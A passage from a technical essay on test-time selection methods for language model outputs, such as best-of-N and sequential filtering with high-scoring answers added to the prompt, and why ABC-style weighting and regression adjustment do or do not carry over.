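However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critiques. The reward model trained on them writes out its reasoning before it scores a story, while the score-only version predicts a number directly. Writing out the reasoning may account for some of the difference. The results also come from only one or two runs of each method. A human expert's feedback may be harder to learn from than another model's.

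### Changing what the model proposes

All the methods so far change how designers score or select responses. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, change the responses themselves by adding high-scoring answers to the prompt:

1. Sample an answer and score it.
2. If the score is above a threshold, add the answer to the prompt.
3. Sample the next answer from the longer prompt.
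4. Repeat, then return the highest-scoring answer.

Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different styles. A good answer in the prompt makes it more likely that the text comes from a good writer, so the model's next answer is more likely to be good too.

For example, suppose that a careful writer accounts for 10% of the mixture and a careless one for 90%. A problem has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and both get the same high score. The careful writer gives the correct answer 50% of the time and the tempting one 2% of the time. The careless writer gives them 5% and 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model's next answer depends on what is already in the prompt:

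| Answer in the prompt | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of the tempting answer | Correct share of high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 18.2% | 34% |
| Correct | 28.7% | 10.5% | 73% |
| Tempting | 5.5% | 19.8% | 22% |

No acceptance rule could change the 34% figure, because both answers have the same score. Sequential filtering can change it, and so can either reduce or increase the insufficiency error relative to the target. The first high-scoring answer is more likely to be the tempting one, which makes the next answer worse. Averaged over both possibilities, the correct share rises only to 39%.

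*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* rules out this problem by assuming that the best writer is the one most likely to produce any high-scoring answer. Under that assumption, the method can need far fewer samples than ordinary best-of-N on hard problems. If best-of-N needs 10,000 samples and collecting enough high-scoring examples takes 100, the method can need roughly √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper acknowledges that the loop can amplify the reward model's errors if the assumption fails.

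In tests on mathematics and science questions, the method was generally more accurate than best-of-N with the same number of samples. Best-of-N caught up on three of the five benchmarks as the number of samples grew. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 were worse. With a different reward model, accuracy fell slightly at the largest sample sizes.

ABC analysts also change their proposals to save computation, but they correct for the change. They draw parameter values from a distribution q(θ) that favours promising regions, then weight each accepted value by π(θ)/q(θ). Li and Fearnhead prove that with a good choice of q, a fixed number of simulations can be enough even as the data set grows. Sequential filtering has no such weights. Designers could add them, because a language model can calculate the probability of its own answers, but the weights would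 restore the original base distribution and its 34% limit.

### Why regression adjustment does not carry over

Designers might want to apply ABC's regression adjustment to responses. For example, they might learn how responses change as scores rise, then use that to shift a response from a score of 2 to a score of 6. Because a response is text, they would have to change its internal representation or have a model rewrite it.

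Even a perfect shift would increase error as well as quality. In the earlier example with normal errors, moving from 2 to 6 would add 2 points each to expected quality and expected error.

In that example, only about one in 90,000 of the base model's responses also scores above 6. The line would therefore be fitted to ordinary responses, with almost no data to test whether it still holds at 6. ABC's adjustment fails in a similar way when the model is incompatible with the observed statistic. Designers are in a weaker position than ABC users because they choose the desired score themselves and have no observed response showing that a good answer can have it.

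If the desired score is within the base model's usual range, designers don't need the statistical adjustment, because they can sample more responses and keep the ones with that score. If it is outside that range, they can ask a model to rewrite its responses and have someone judge each rewrite as a new proposal, because a higher score from the same reward model is not enough to show that the rewrite is better.
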